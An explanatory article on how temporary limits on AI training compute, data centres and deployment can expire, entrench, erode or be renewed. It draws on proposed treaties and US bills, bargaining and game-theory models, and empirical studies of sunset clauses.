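# What happens to temporary limits on AI compute and deployment: expiry, entrenchment, erosion or renewal

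## What a temporary AI limit is and the ways it can end

A temporary limit on artificial intelligence is a restriction on building or releasing AI systems that comes with an end date, a review date or a condition that ends it. Its advocates mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems, and governments time to write rules before companies build them. People usually call a limit a moratorium or a pause when it halts an activity outright while officials prepare the rules. A limit's wording only partly determines whether it turns out to be temporary and whether it binds anyone while it lasts.

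### Training, data centres and deployment

Companies train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the seconds they run. A compute cap forbids training runs above a set total, while a compute threshold allows them but imposes duties, such as notifying a regulator.

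A government can instead limit data-centre capacity, the stock of buildings, power and chips on which AI runs. This is less targeted, because the chips that train new models also run existing ones for customers, which is called inference. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. The definition in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) covers any facility that develops or operates AI models at scale, and any facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Centres already running could keep operating. Exempting those who already operate when a limit begins is called grandfathering, and it favours firms already in the market.

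Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A limit on deployment usually delays a model's release or requires the developer to get approval first. It does not restrict training, and it may not restrict the developer's own use of an unreleased model, which is a large gap when companies use their models to build better ones.

Most proposals limit compute, for practical reasons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing operations are easy to define and count. The chips that perform them are expensive and specialised, the most advanced models need thousands of these chips, and Taiwan produces most of the world's supply.

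Counting operations also lets an inspector turn a limit on training into a limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Training a forbidden model in secret would therefore take a very long time or require a cluster big enough for inspectors to find. Compute is only a proxy for capability, however, and the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

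### Four outcomes

Suppose a legislature forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP for two years while a new agency writes safety rules.

*Expiry* means that a limit ends on or before its planned date and nothing equivalent replaces it. For example, the two-year cap might lapse, and developers would go back to larger runs.

The cap may also stay after the agency finishes its rules, because officials and firms that gained from it defend it. This is a *ratchet*, in which a limit outlasts its original reason, becomes permanent or grows stricter, and is hard to reverse.

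Under *erosion*, the cap formally remains in force but stops constraining developers. They win exemptions, hide their runs, exploit weak enforcement or get the same capability from fewer operations.

Finally, the legislature may hold a review that could go either way, and then extend, change or end the cap. This is called *deliberate renewal*, although it includes a decision to end the cap. It differs from expiry because the legislature weighs the case for the cap before letting it end. If the legislature re-enacts the cap every two years without looking at the evidence, the cap is a ratchet, even if the statute sets an end date.

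A limit that becomes permanent is not necessarily a ratchet either. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a model for the draft by Scher and colleagues, entered into force in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years to choose between indefinite extension and further fixed terms. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, while the danger it addressed remained. This was a deliberate renewal, though it set no later date for deciding whether the treaty should continue. The parties still meet every five years to review how the treaty is working.

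A single limit can have two outcomes at once, because a law can stay in force while its effect changes. A legislature might deliberately renew its cap after honest hearings while the cap erodes, because better algorithms let developers use a tenth of the operations to reach the capability that legislators wanted to hold back. A ratchet can also coincide with erosion, since a permit rule may stop restraining the largest developers but still keep out newcomers who cannot afford the paperwork.

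### What happens if nobody acts

The main choice in designing a temporary limit is what happens if the legislature does nothing. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a US Senate bill, includes such a clause. According to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme for advanced AI that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Supporters of a restriction with a sunset clause must assemble a majority a second time to keep it, perhaps after the alarm that produced the first majority has faded.

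A limit that continues until repeal puts the burden of acting on those who want to end it. The data-centre bill would create this kind of limit, although its wording looks conditional. It would halt construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that also "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress could therefore pass the safety law the sponsors want but leave the halt in force by omitting the termination clause. In the United States, renewal and repeal both need the approval of both chambers and either the president's signature or a veto override, so a deadlock would end a limit that needs renewal but preserve one that needs repeal.

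The remaining type of limit ends when a condition is met. In an agreement, such a term is called a relaxation condition. Drafters who use one don't have to guess a date, which helps when nobody knows how hard the problem is. The dispute then becomes whether the condition has been met and who certifies it. Anyone can check whether a department has published rules, but experts could dispute for years whether researchers know how to control a system more capable than themselves.

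An agreement can also set different defaults for different limits. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the head of a technical body could change the compute limits immediately when inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If they disagreed, an emergency tightening would lapse while the original cap remained.

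### Three proposals

That draft agreement, published in November 2025 by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, is the strictest of the prominent proposals. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Member states would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

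Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the training compute of some existing models, to leave a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They would also restrict research into better algorithms. Their technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including some above the cap. Those exemptions would make the agreement easier to tolerate, but they could also begin to erode the limit.

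The draft sets no end date for the restrictions, which are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. The suggested conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously. The draft leaves the details open and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

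AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, deals mainly with American developers and sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, and would end the pause once it had rules under which training could resume.

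A looser version would set minimum shares of a company's compute for certain uses, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. By default the company would publish the code and results of its safety research. The regulator would then not have to distinguish safety work from capability work, because a company that counted capability research as safety research would be sharing it with competitors. The government would adjust the shares based on how capable it measured the models to be.

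Instead of setting minimum shares, a rule could let companies use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The permitted level of capability would rise automatically as newer models reached that age, so nobody would have to decide when to lift the rule.

The most ambitious option is to cap risk itself. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which would have to stay below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month. That ceiling is very high, since three companies at it for 18 months would run a combined risk of about 42 percent if their risks were independent. The AI Futures Project offers the 1 percent figure as an example, based on a scenario in which the risk of AI takeover is 75 percent if AI development proceeds at full speed, and the United States could cut it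 to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China.

How long any of these measures lasted would also depend on rivalry with China. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, and it expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It would prefer an international agreement to replace the domestic limits before then.

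*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a permanent prohibition with a temporary pause. The prohibition would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would start at once and also cover less capable systems, including any trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the cap in the draft international agreement, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI and, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*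 (2026), its approval before any public deployment.

The end condition is easier to check than a consensus on alignment, but it depends on people who may not want to meet it. A cabinet department needs money from Congress and appointees from the president, so either could prolong the pause by doing nothing. An administration that wanted to end the pause quickly could do so with minimal rules. The bill has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

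### What each side fears

Supporters of a limit fear that it will be too weak to last. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to slow developers later may change its mind before then. Rivalry adds to the pressure against a limit. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A limit that collapses could also leave an overhang, a build-up of unused chips and methods that allows a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project expects this danger to be greater under an international agreement because it would last longer and let more unused compute accumulate.

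Opponents fear a limit that never ends. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed to the permanent half of the Sanders and Casar bill, which would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". If Schlangen's reading is right, ending the pause would free very little, because the permanent ban would cover many of the systems that the pause had held back. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. The dispute depends on how a future department and the courts would interpret "automate", which the pause's end condition does not settle.

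## What theory predicts about lapse, renewal and entrenchment

Scholars have modelled both how a temporary limit might lapse and how it might never end, though mostly for tax breaks and emergency powers. Much depends on who has to maintain the limit. A legislature can enforce its own law for as long as its members agree to keep it, but rival states have no court to hold them to a promise.

### Bargaining over renewal

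Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, argues that whether a legislature renews a temporary law depends on whether veto players can accept the policy that returns if the law expires, rather than on how well the law works. Veto players are people whose consent a bill needs to pass. In the United States they include the president, the median member of the House majority and the sixtieth senator, whose vote overcomes a filibuster.

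Suppose AI policy runs along a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a total ban on training new models). One veto player's ideal policy is 40 and the other's is 60, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. A temporary cap on training compute is at 55.

If the country has almost no other AI rules, expiry might return policy to 10. The player at 40 then votes to renew, because the cap is 15 points away and the fallback is 30 points away. The player at 60 also votes to renew, because the cap is 5 points away and the fallback is 50 points away.

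Now suppose the legislature has since passed some modest safety rules, so that expiry would return policy to 35. The player at 60 still wants the cap, but the player at 40 is now only 5 points from the fallback and blocks renewal. The cap lapses, although it works as well as before and nobody has changed their mind about it.

A permanent cap at 55 would survive in both cases, because the player at 60 would veto any loosening and the player at 40 would veto any tightening.

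In the second case, the cap at 55 lapses completely only if the players must accept or reject it unchanged. If they can amend it, they could agree on a weaker cap between 35 and 45, which both would prefer to the fallback of 35. Oh counts an extension with amendments as a renewal. The fallback survives all bargaining only if it lies between 40 and 60, where any change makes one player worse off.

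When both players would strongly dislike the policy that follows expiry, they can change the cap's terms at renewal. If expiry would return policy to 10, both prefer anything from 40 to 60 to letting the cap expire, so whoever drafts the renewal bill could tighten the cap to 60 or loosen it to 40 and the other player would still consent. Neither player would have this opportunity under a permanent cap.

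Elections can also change the outcome by replacing the players. If someone whose ideal is 30 succeeds the player at 40 and the fallback is still 10, the newcomer is 25 points from the cap but 20 from the fallback. An unchanged renewal would therefore fail, although a cap at 50 or below could pass.

Legislators may adopt an AI cap to buy time for writing rules, but in this model each rule they pass makes the fallback of having no cap more tolerable and the cap harder to renew, even if the rules are too weak to replace it. The cap would then lapse because of gridlock, and the lapse would be weak evidence about whether the danger had passed. This simple version of the model leaves out vote trading across issues, which could save a cap that one of the players dislikes.

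### Learning or lobbying

The players in Oh's model already know which policy they want, which is doubtful when the technology is new. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues for expiry dates because legislators lack information. When they vote a second time, they know at least as much as they did the first time. This helps most when the first decision was probably wrong. If it was probably right, a second vote takes extra time and effort and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

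Gersen also expects expiry dates to limit the damage from panic. People tend to overestimate a danger they can easily picture, such as a recent plane crash, and politicians often cannot resist the demand for action. A temporary law puts off the long-term commitment until the alarm has had time to fade, although it does not correct people's beliefs. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding on similar grounds, arguing that it would oblige Congress "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot".

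A short term can protect a law while it lasts. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year when they can wait and block its renewal. Congress did repeal the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 three years into its five-year term, amid anger that it favoured merchants over farmers, but Gersen considers such early repeals relatively rare. Adler and Walker (2020) later argued more broadly for regular reauthorisation, which they said would strengthen the partnership between Congress and the agencies that carry out its laws.

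*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) recommends the opposite of Gersen's presumption, favouring laws with no end date, because Congress can amend those too when it learns something new. Kysar's example is a ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the country, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008, after scientists had agreed that such travel posed no health risk. But the correction took fifteen years, which seems to support Gersen's position more than Kysar's.

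Kysar's stronger argument is that interest groups have to keep paying to stop a temporary law from expiring. Legislators can let a law expire by doing nothing, so a threat of expiry is more credible than a threat of repeal. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who promises a client to fight for a permanent tax break, warns that it is a long shot, and then strikes a deal in Congress for a one-year extension, after which "your client thinks you're a hero". One member of Congress answered "I'd lose all my friends!" when a staff member asked why such tax breaks never became permanent.

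Interest groups might pay less for a temporary law than for a permanent one and still end up paying more in total. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to a company, and the company values next year's money at δ times this year's, where δ is its discount factor. A permanent law is then worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + …, or *v*/(1 − δ). A law that lasts *n* years with no hope of renewal is worth *v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, a five-year law is worth about 41 percent of a permanent one. Gersen points out that legislators should therefore get a lower price for the five-year law, but they can sell it again when it expires. Kysar adds that limits on campaign contributions make repeated payments more useful to a politician than a single large one.

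Gersen and Kysar also disagree about what happens when lobbyists and legislators keep meeting. Gersen expects lobbyists to become more honest, because legislators can punish a company at the next renewal for misleading them at the last one. Kysar expects frequent contact to draw legislators towards the company's point of view.

Gersen's examples are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that it barely affected whom employers hired, but it let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. It renewed some environmental programmes by changing only the date and rewrote others extensively. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, raises a problem for Kysar's account as well, because many temporary laws do expire or become permanent, and either outcome ends the stream of payments.

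Kysar also doubts that the public mostly overreacts to new risks. People weigh immediate losses more heavily than distant ones, and they tolerate dangers they have got used to. If most voters underrate the danger from AI for these reasons, an expiry date gives them a second chance to defeat the cap.

Gersen also acknowledges that companies may respond to a temporary rule by waiting for it to expire. A developer under a two-year compute cap might stockpile chips and postpone its largest training run, whereas a permanent cap would have made it change its research plans. Legislators reviewing the temporary cap would then learn how companies behave while they wait, not how they would behave under a permanent one.

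Gersen's and Kysar's positions are closer on AI than on legislation in general. Gersen's presumption in favour of temporary laws is meant for newly recognised risks, and Kysar's presumption against them is weaker for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too broadly.

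Companies that receive a tax break lobby to renew it, and this pressure keeps tax breaks in force. Most companies under a compute cap would lobby to end it, so the cap would tend to end unless some organised group gained from keeping it.

### Why a limit might only tighten

The best-known version of the ratchet comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argues that government grows abruptly during a war or depression and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Econlib's *Government Growth* explains that wartime powers tend to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from World War II. Whether a crisis has this effect also depends on the ideological climate at the time, which either checks the government or helps it to grow, according to the F. A. Hayek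 Program's summary of the argument.

A more specific explanation concerns incumbents, the firms already in the market when a limit takes effect. Kysar draws on the economists Mancur Olson, who argued that small organised groups can defeat larger unorganised ones, and George Stigler, who argued that industries seek regulation to keep competitors out. Suppose a licensing rule earns four established AI companies $50 million a year each by excluding rivals, and costs 100 million users $5 a year each. The users lose $500 million in total and the companies gain $200 million, but hardly anyone will campaign over $5, while each company can afford lobbyists.

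Whether an AI limit creates such winners depends on its form. A flat cap on training runs mainly hurts the largest developers, because few others could afford to exceed it. An expensive licence, or a construction halt that spares existing data centres, gives incumbents a reason to defend the limit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have both effects. It would stop the leading developers from training larger models but let them keep using models above the cap, which no newcomer could legally train.

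Repeated renewal can also create defenders. Eyal-Cohen traces the history of the US tax credit for business research, which Congress enacted as a temporary measure in 1981. The credit lapsed several times, and Congress revived it, sometimes retroactively, before making it permanent. By then it had grown in size and scope. Eyal-Cohen attributes this to path dependence, in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. A compute cap could develop in the same way if inspectors, compliance firms and research groups came to depend on it for income.

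Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, criticize the ratchet theory of executive power. They object that it does not explain why powers would rise but not fall, and that it makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the changes. They think long-run changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies. They also point to a possible trend in the other direction, the expansion of individual rights.

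Legislative bargaining can supply half of the missing mechanism. Suppose the veto players' ideals are again 40 and 60, and permanent AI rules are set at 45. Neither player can change the rules without the other. A frightening accident moves their ideals to 55 and 75 for a year, and they pass a permanent cap at 58. When the alarm passes, their ideals return to 40 and 60, but the player at 60 blocks any return to 45. This resembles the ratchet that John Q (2010) describes on the blog Crooked Timber, in which a position is stable until something pushes it in one direction.

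But the same steps can also loosen the rules. A year of enthusiasm for AI could move the players to 25 and 45, and they could replace the cap at 58 with rules at 42. Once the enthusiasm had faded, the player at 40 would block any attempt to restore the cap. Deadlock therefore explains why policy stays where a shock leaves it, but not why shocks should keep pushing towards stricter rules, and on that point Posner and Vermeule's criticism stands.

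An expiry date would interrupt the sequence. If the cap at 58 ended after two years and policy fell back to 45, the player at 40 would refuse to renew it, and no compromise would suit both players. Gersen recounts that Elbridge Gerry made much the same point when the First Congress debated import duties, warning that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal.

A crisis law can also last because people still want it. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), Posner and Vermeule argue that emergencies often free a country from a harmful status quo. They trace social security and labour regulation to the Great Depression. If an AI limit outlived the scare that prompted it, its age alone would not show whether it was a ratchet or a good rule that legislators had previously been unable to pass.

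### Promises between rivals

When two rival states agree to cap training compute, no court can punish either one for cheating. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state gets a benefit of 3 a year if both comply and 1 if both break the cap. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, a state gets more by breaking the cap whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks the cap too.

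The calculation changes if the states expect to face each other indefinitely. Let each comply until the other cheats, and then never comply again. Permanent compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ), by the same sum as before. A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A state that cheats gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, and the later losses at least match the gain if next year counts at least half as much as this one. Even then, the model shows only that compliance can last, because two states that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

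The threshold depends on what each government believes about AI. If a government thinks a lead in AI would be worth 21 instead of 5, δ must be at least 18/20, or 0.9. If it thinks the winner could make retaliation impossible, no amount of patience would be enough. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" comes close to that belief. Fear of a race lowers the threshold. If both states value an unrestrained race at −3 instead of 1, and think that complying alone would be worse still, it falls to 2/8, or 0.25.

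Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If a state needs two years to discover its rival's secret training run, the rival collects the payoff of 5 twice before retaliation begins. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71.

In this model, neither state ever complies if the final date is known. Both cheat in the last year because they have no future cooperation to lose. Both can foresee this the year before, so they know that complying then would earn them nothing in the last year, and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. This result requires both states to reason that far ahead and to have nothing else at stake. A state that also values trade with its rival, or hopes for another agreement later, still has something to lose in the final year.

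The result is less severe if the states might renew the agreement. Suppose the agreement continues from each year to the next with probability *p*, and if it ends, both states get the same payoffs whether or not they complied earlier. Next year's cooperation is then worth only *p*δ as much as this year's, so compliance requires *p*δ ≥ 0.5. With δ at 0.9, the chance of renewal must be at least 56 percent. If the states are less patient, with δ at 0.6, it must be at least 83 percent.

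Longer terms make this easier. The temptation to cheat is greatest in the last year of a term. If δ is 0.9 and the states decide on renewal only every fifth year, a 23 percent chance of renewal is enough to deter cheating even in that year, because renewal would bring five more years of mutual restraint.

### Conditions for each outcome

| Outcome | Legislative bargaining | Learning and lobbying | Ratchet | Rivals without a court |
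|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The fallback lies between the veto players' ideals | Companies under the limit organise against it and no organised group gains from it | The alarm fades before a fixed end date | A known end date, or a low chance of renewal, leads a state to quit openly |
| Ratchet | A permanent limit outlives its reason, but one veto player still prefers it | A group that gains from the limit secures renewals without a real review | Crises keep pushing towards stricter rules and incumbents defend the result | No prediction |
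| Erosion | Technology weakens the limit and one veto player blocks an update | Companies win exemptions | Barriers to newcomers survive after the limit stops restraining the leaders | States cheat in secret because detection is slow |
| Deliberate renewal | Both veto players prefer some extension to the fallback | Uncertainty is high and legislators use what they have learned | No prediction | Renewal is likely enough to deter cheating but not certain |

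Bargaining can produce erosion even if everyone obeys the law. Suppose better algorithms reduce the effective strictness of a permanent cap from 55 to 45. The player whose ideal is 40 prefers the weaker cap and vetoes any update. If the cap had an expiry date and a fallback of 10, the same player would have to bargain, and would accept a return to 55 rather than lose the cap altogether.

An expiry date can therefore help keep a domestic cap effective, but between rival states a fixed end date weakens the reason to comply. A review that could end the limit also weakens that reason, because rivals may doubt that the limit will continue. With annual decisions and δ at 0.9, the chance of renewal would have to be between 56 and 100 percent for rivals to comply while the outcome of the review remained open.

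None of these models can show which case a real AI limit would fall into, because nobody can measure a future senator's ideal policy or a rival government's patience in advance, and after a lapse it is too easy to pick values that would have predicted it. The models also take the danger from AI as given. Two people who agreed on every step of the bargaining could still disagree about whether a twenty-year-old cap was a ratchet if only one of them thought researchers had learned to control advanced AI.

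## What statistical studies and experiments show about sunset clauses

Few studies have counted how often temporary laws end, and their results differ. Most of the temporary laws in one study of Israel had expired, while a group of American states kept about four in five of the agencies and laws that came up for termination. Neither figure predicts what will happen to a limit on AI, partly because legislators choose which laws get an expiry date.

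### How often temporary laws and agencies end

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He found that most had expired, contrary to the common scholarly assumption that such laws rarely end. However, "most" could mean anything above half, and a law that expired may first have been extended for years. The Knesset also made little use of temporary laws as experiments, where legislators try a rule and study the results before deciding whether to keep it. Many of these laws therefore probably expired without the review that deliberate renewal requires.

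Temporary laws are common in Israel. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.49 percent in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. In the next Knesset, 100 of the 625 laws passed, or 16 percent, were temporary provisions, according to Shomrim's *The political turmoil*.

The American figures mostly concern agencies. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause in a single law from a general sunset law, which requires the legislature to review and reauthorise agencies or programmes regularly. In Texas, each agency evaluates itself. The staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. The agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it.

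Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and by 2014 only three states had never had one. Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015) gathered the results of 505 reviews in 11 states. A state typically reviews a given board or law every four to twelve years.

| State | Years | Reviews | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
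| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 2007–2014 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| Hawaii and Washington | 2007–2014 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| All 11 states | 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |

The overall rate of 21 percent depends heavily on Ohio, which reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. The rate is 11 percent without Ohio and 7 percent without Ohio and Texas. The Texas numbers come from the commission's own report to the legislature. Baugus and Bose picked states to represent the main kinds of review, not at random, and the years differ by state, so the overall rate is not a national estimate.

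Closing an agency does not always end the rules it enforced. After a review in 2002, Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated people who remove hair with electric current. The board had too few licensees to support itself, but the reviewers wanted regulation to continue. The state moved the work to a new committee under its nursing board, and the restriction on practising electrolysis remained in force.

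Renewal can also bring large changes. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 sunset reports, a sample they call unscientific. Five led to renewal without significant changes, seven to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, two to abolition, and one to a deferred decision. If that pattern is typical, the most common result of a sunset review is an amended agency, and a count of terminations misses most of what the reviews do.

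The rates also apply to single reviews, not to an agency's whole life. If every review carried the same 11 percent chance of termination, about half of agencies would be terminated within six reviews. That would take 24 years with a review every four years and 72 years with one every twelve. The chance probably falls over time, because the weakest agencies are terminated first.

An average like this is of little use for predicting a particular vote if Oh is right that renewal depends on the veto players and on the policy that returns after expiry. Oh proposes estimating the chance of renewal for each law separately, based on how members of Congress voted on the temporary law and how the key legislators have changed since then. The method predicts newcomers' votes from those of colleagues who were present the first time. Analysts could apply it to an AI cap as soon as Congress had voted on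 one. But it assumes that legislators who stay in office keep their views, so it would miss the learning that Gersen hopes for. New evidence about AI could change many votes within a two-year term.

### Why a renewal rate is not the effect of an expiry date

Laws that get an expiry date differ from other laws from the start, so comparing how often the two kinds end can overstate the effect of the date. Statisticians call this problem selection. Suppose a legislature passes 50 restrictions with two-year terms to deal with short emergencies, and 50 permanent ones to deal with lasting problems. Ten years later, 40 of the temporary restrictions (80 percent) and 5 of the permanent ones (10 percent) have ended, a difference of 70 percentage points. If the legislature would have repealed 30 of the temporary restrictions even without expiry dates, the dates ended only 10 more of the 50, an effect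 of 20 percentage points.

Selection can also make expiry dates look weaker than they are. Legislators sometimes put a date on a law they expect to renew, so a high renewal rate among such laws reflects what legislators intended from the start. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives the example of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, which had an official ten-year cost of $1.5 trillion and a projected cost of $2.2 trillion without its expiry dates. A budget watchdog accused Congress of using the dates to hide the true cost and predicted that lawmakers would probably extend the cuts. Congress made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent in 2025.

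For some laws no comparison is possible, because they would not have passed without an expiry date. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), whose results Underhill and Ayres report, tried to measure how often this happens. They randomly sampled 1,025 bills introduced in the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31 percent had a time limit. Of these, 13 percent became law (roughly 41 of 318), compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills (roughly 35 of 707).

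That gap may also reflect which kinds of bills get time limits. A bill that extends a popular programme for another five years has a time limit and would probably pass in any form. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used a statistical model to estimate that adding a sunset clause raises a bill's probability of passage by about 60 percent, or 20 percent if the bill already has another time limit. If the 60 percent is a proportional increase on the 5 percent rate for permanent bills, it would raise passage to 8 percent, so most of the gap between 5 and 13 percent would come from other differences between the bills. Fagan and Bilgel also assume that a sunset clause makes a bill easier to enact, which is much of what a sceptic would want tested. Their analysis covers one Congress and does not separate bills by the party that opposed them.

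### Winning consent for a limit

An experimenter can avoid selection by deciding at random which version of a law has an expiry date. Underhill and Ayres did this with 1,639 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks in autumn 2019. Each person read about one liberal, neutral or conservative proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The liberal drug law would have allowed supervised places for drug use, the neutral one would have trained police and paramedics to respond to overdoses, and the conservative one would have increased penalties for possession.

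A third of the participants read a version of the law with no end date. Another third read that it would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read that it would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked, which Underhill and Ayres call a conditional sunset. Participants then rated their support on a seven-point scale.

Neither kind of clause changed support across the whole sample, but liberals became less opposed to conservative laws. Their average support rose from 2.70 with no end date to 3.25 with an ordinary sunset clause and 3.33 with a conditional one, though they remained on the opposing side of the scale's midpoint of 4. Conservatives' support for liberal laws did not rise, averaging 3.92 with no end date, 3.74 with an ordinary clause and 3.84 with a conditional one. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because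 liberals compromised and conservatives did not reciprocate. They argue that if legislators behave the same way, frequent use of sunset clauses could gradually move the law in a conservative direction.

The evidence for a difference between the two sides is weaker than the title suggests. Only 58 to 68 conservatives read each version of the liberal laws. The published standard errors imply a margin of roughly 0.75 points either way on the change in their support, so it could have truly risen as much as it did among liberals. Underhill and Ayres acknowledge that they did not design the study to detect subgroup effects and did not correct for running many tests. They had also expected both sides to respond equally, and looked for explanations only after seeing the results. One possible explanation is that liberals cared more about the laws' goals of reducing overdose deaths and improving the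 health of people on Medicaid, both of which were fairly liberal.

The participants were not legislators and faced no lobbying, but the results still give little reason to expect an expiry date to turn opponents of an AI cap into supporters. At most, it might win over people who were already close to accepting the cap. A sunset clause may also reduce support among people who already favor a law. Liberals rated liberal laws at 5.24 with no end date and 4.92 with an ordinary sunset clause, although that drop could be due to chance.

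In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) found that a time limit's effect on approval depends on the alternatives people have in mind. In three survey experiments in 2016, they asked Jewish Israelis to approve or reject a policy that would let the security service use physical means when interrogating Jewish citizens suspected of terrorism. In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, 60 percent approved a new policy with a time limit and 55 percent approved a new permanent one, a difference that could be due to chance.

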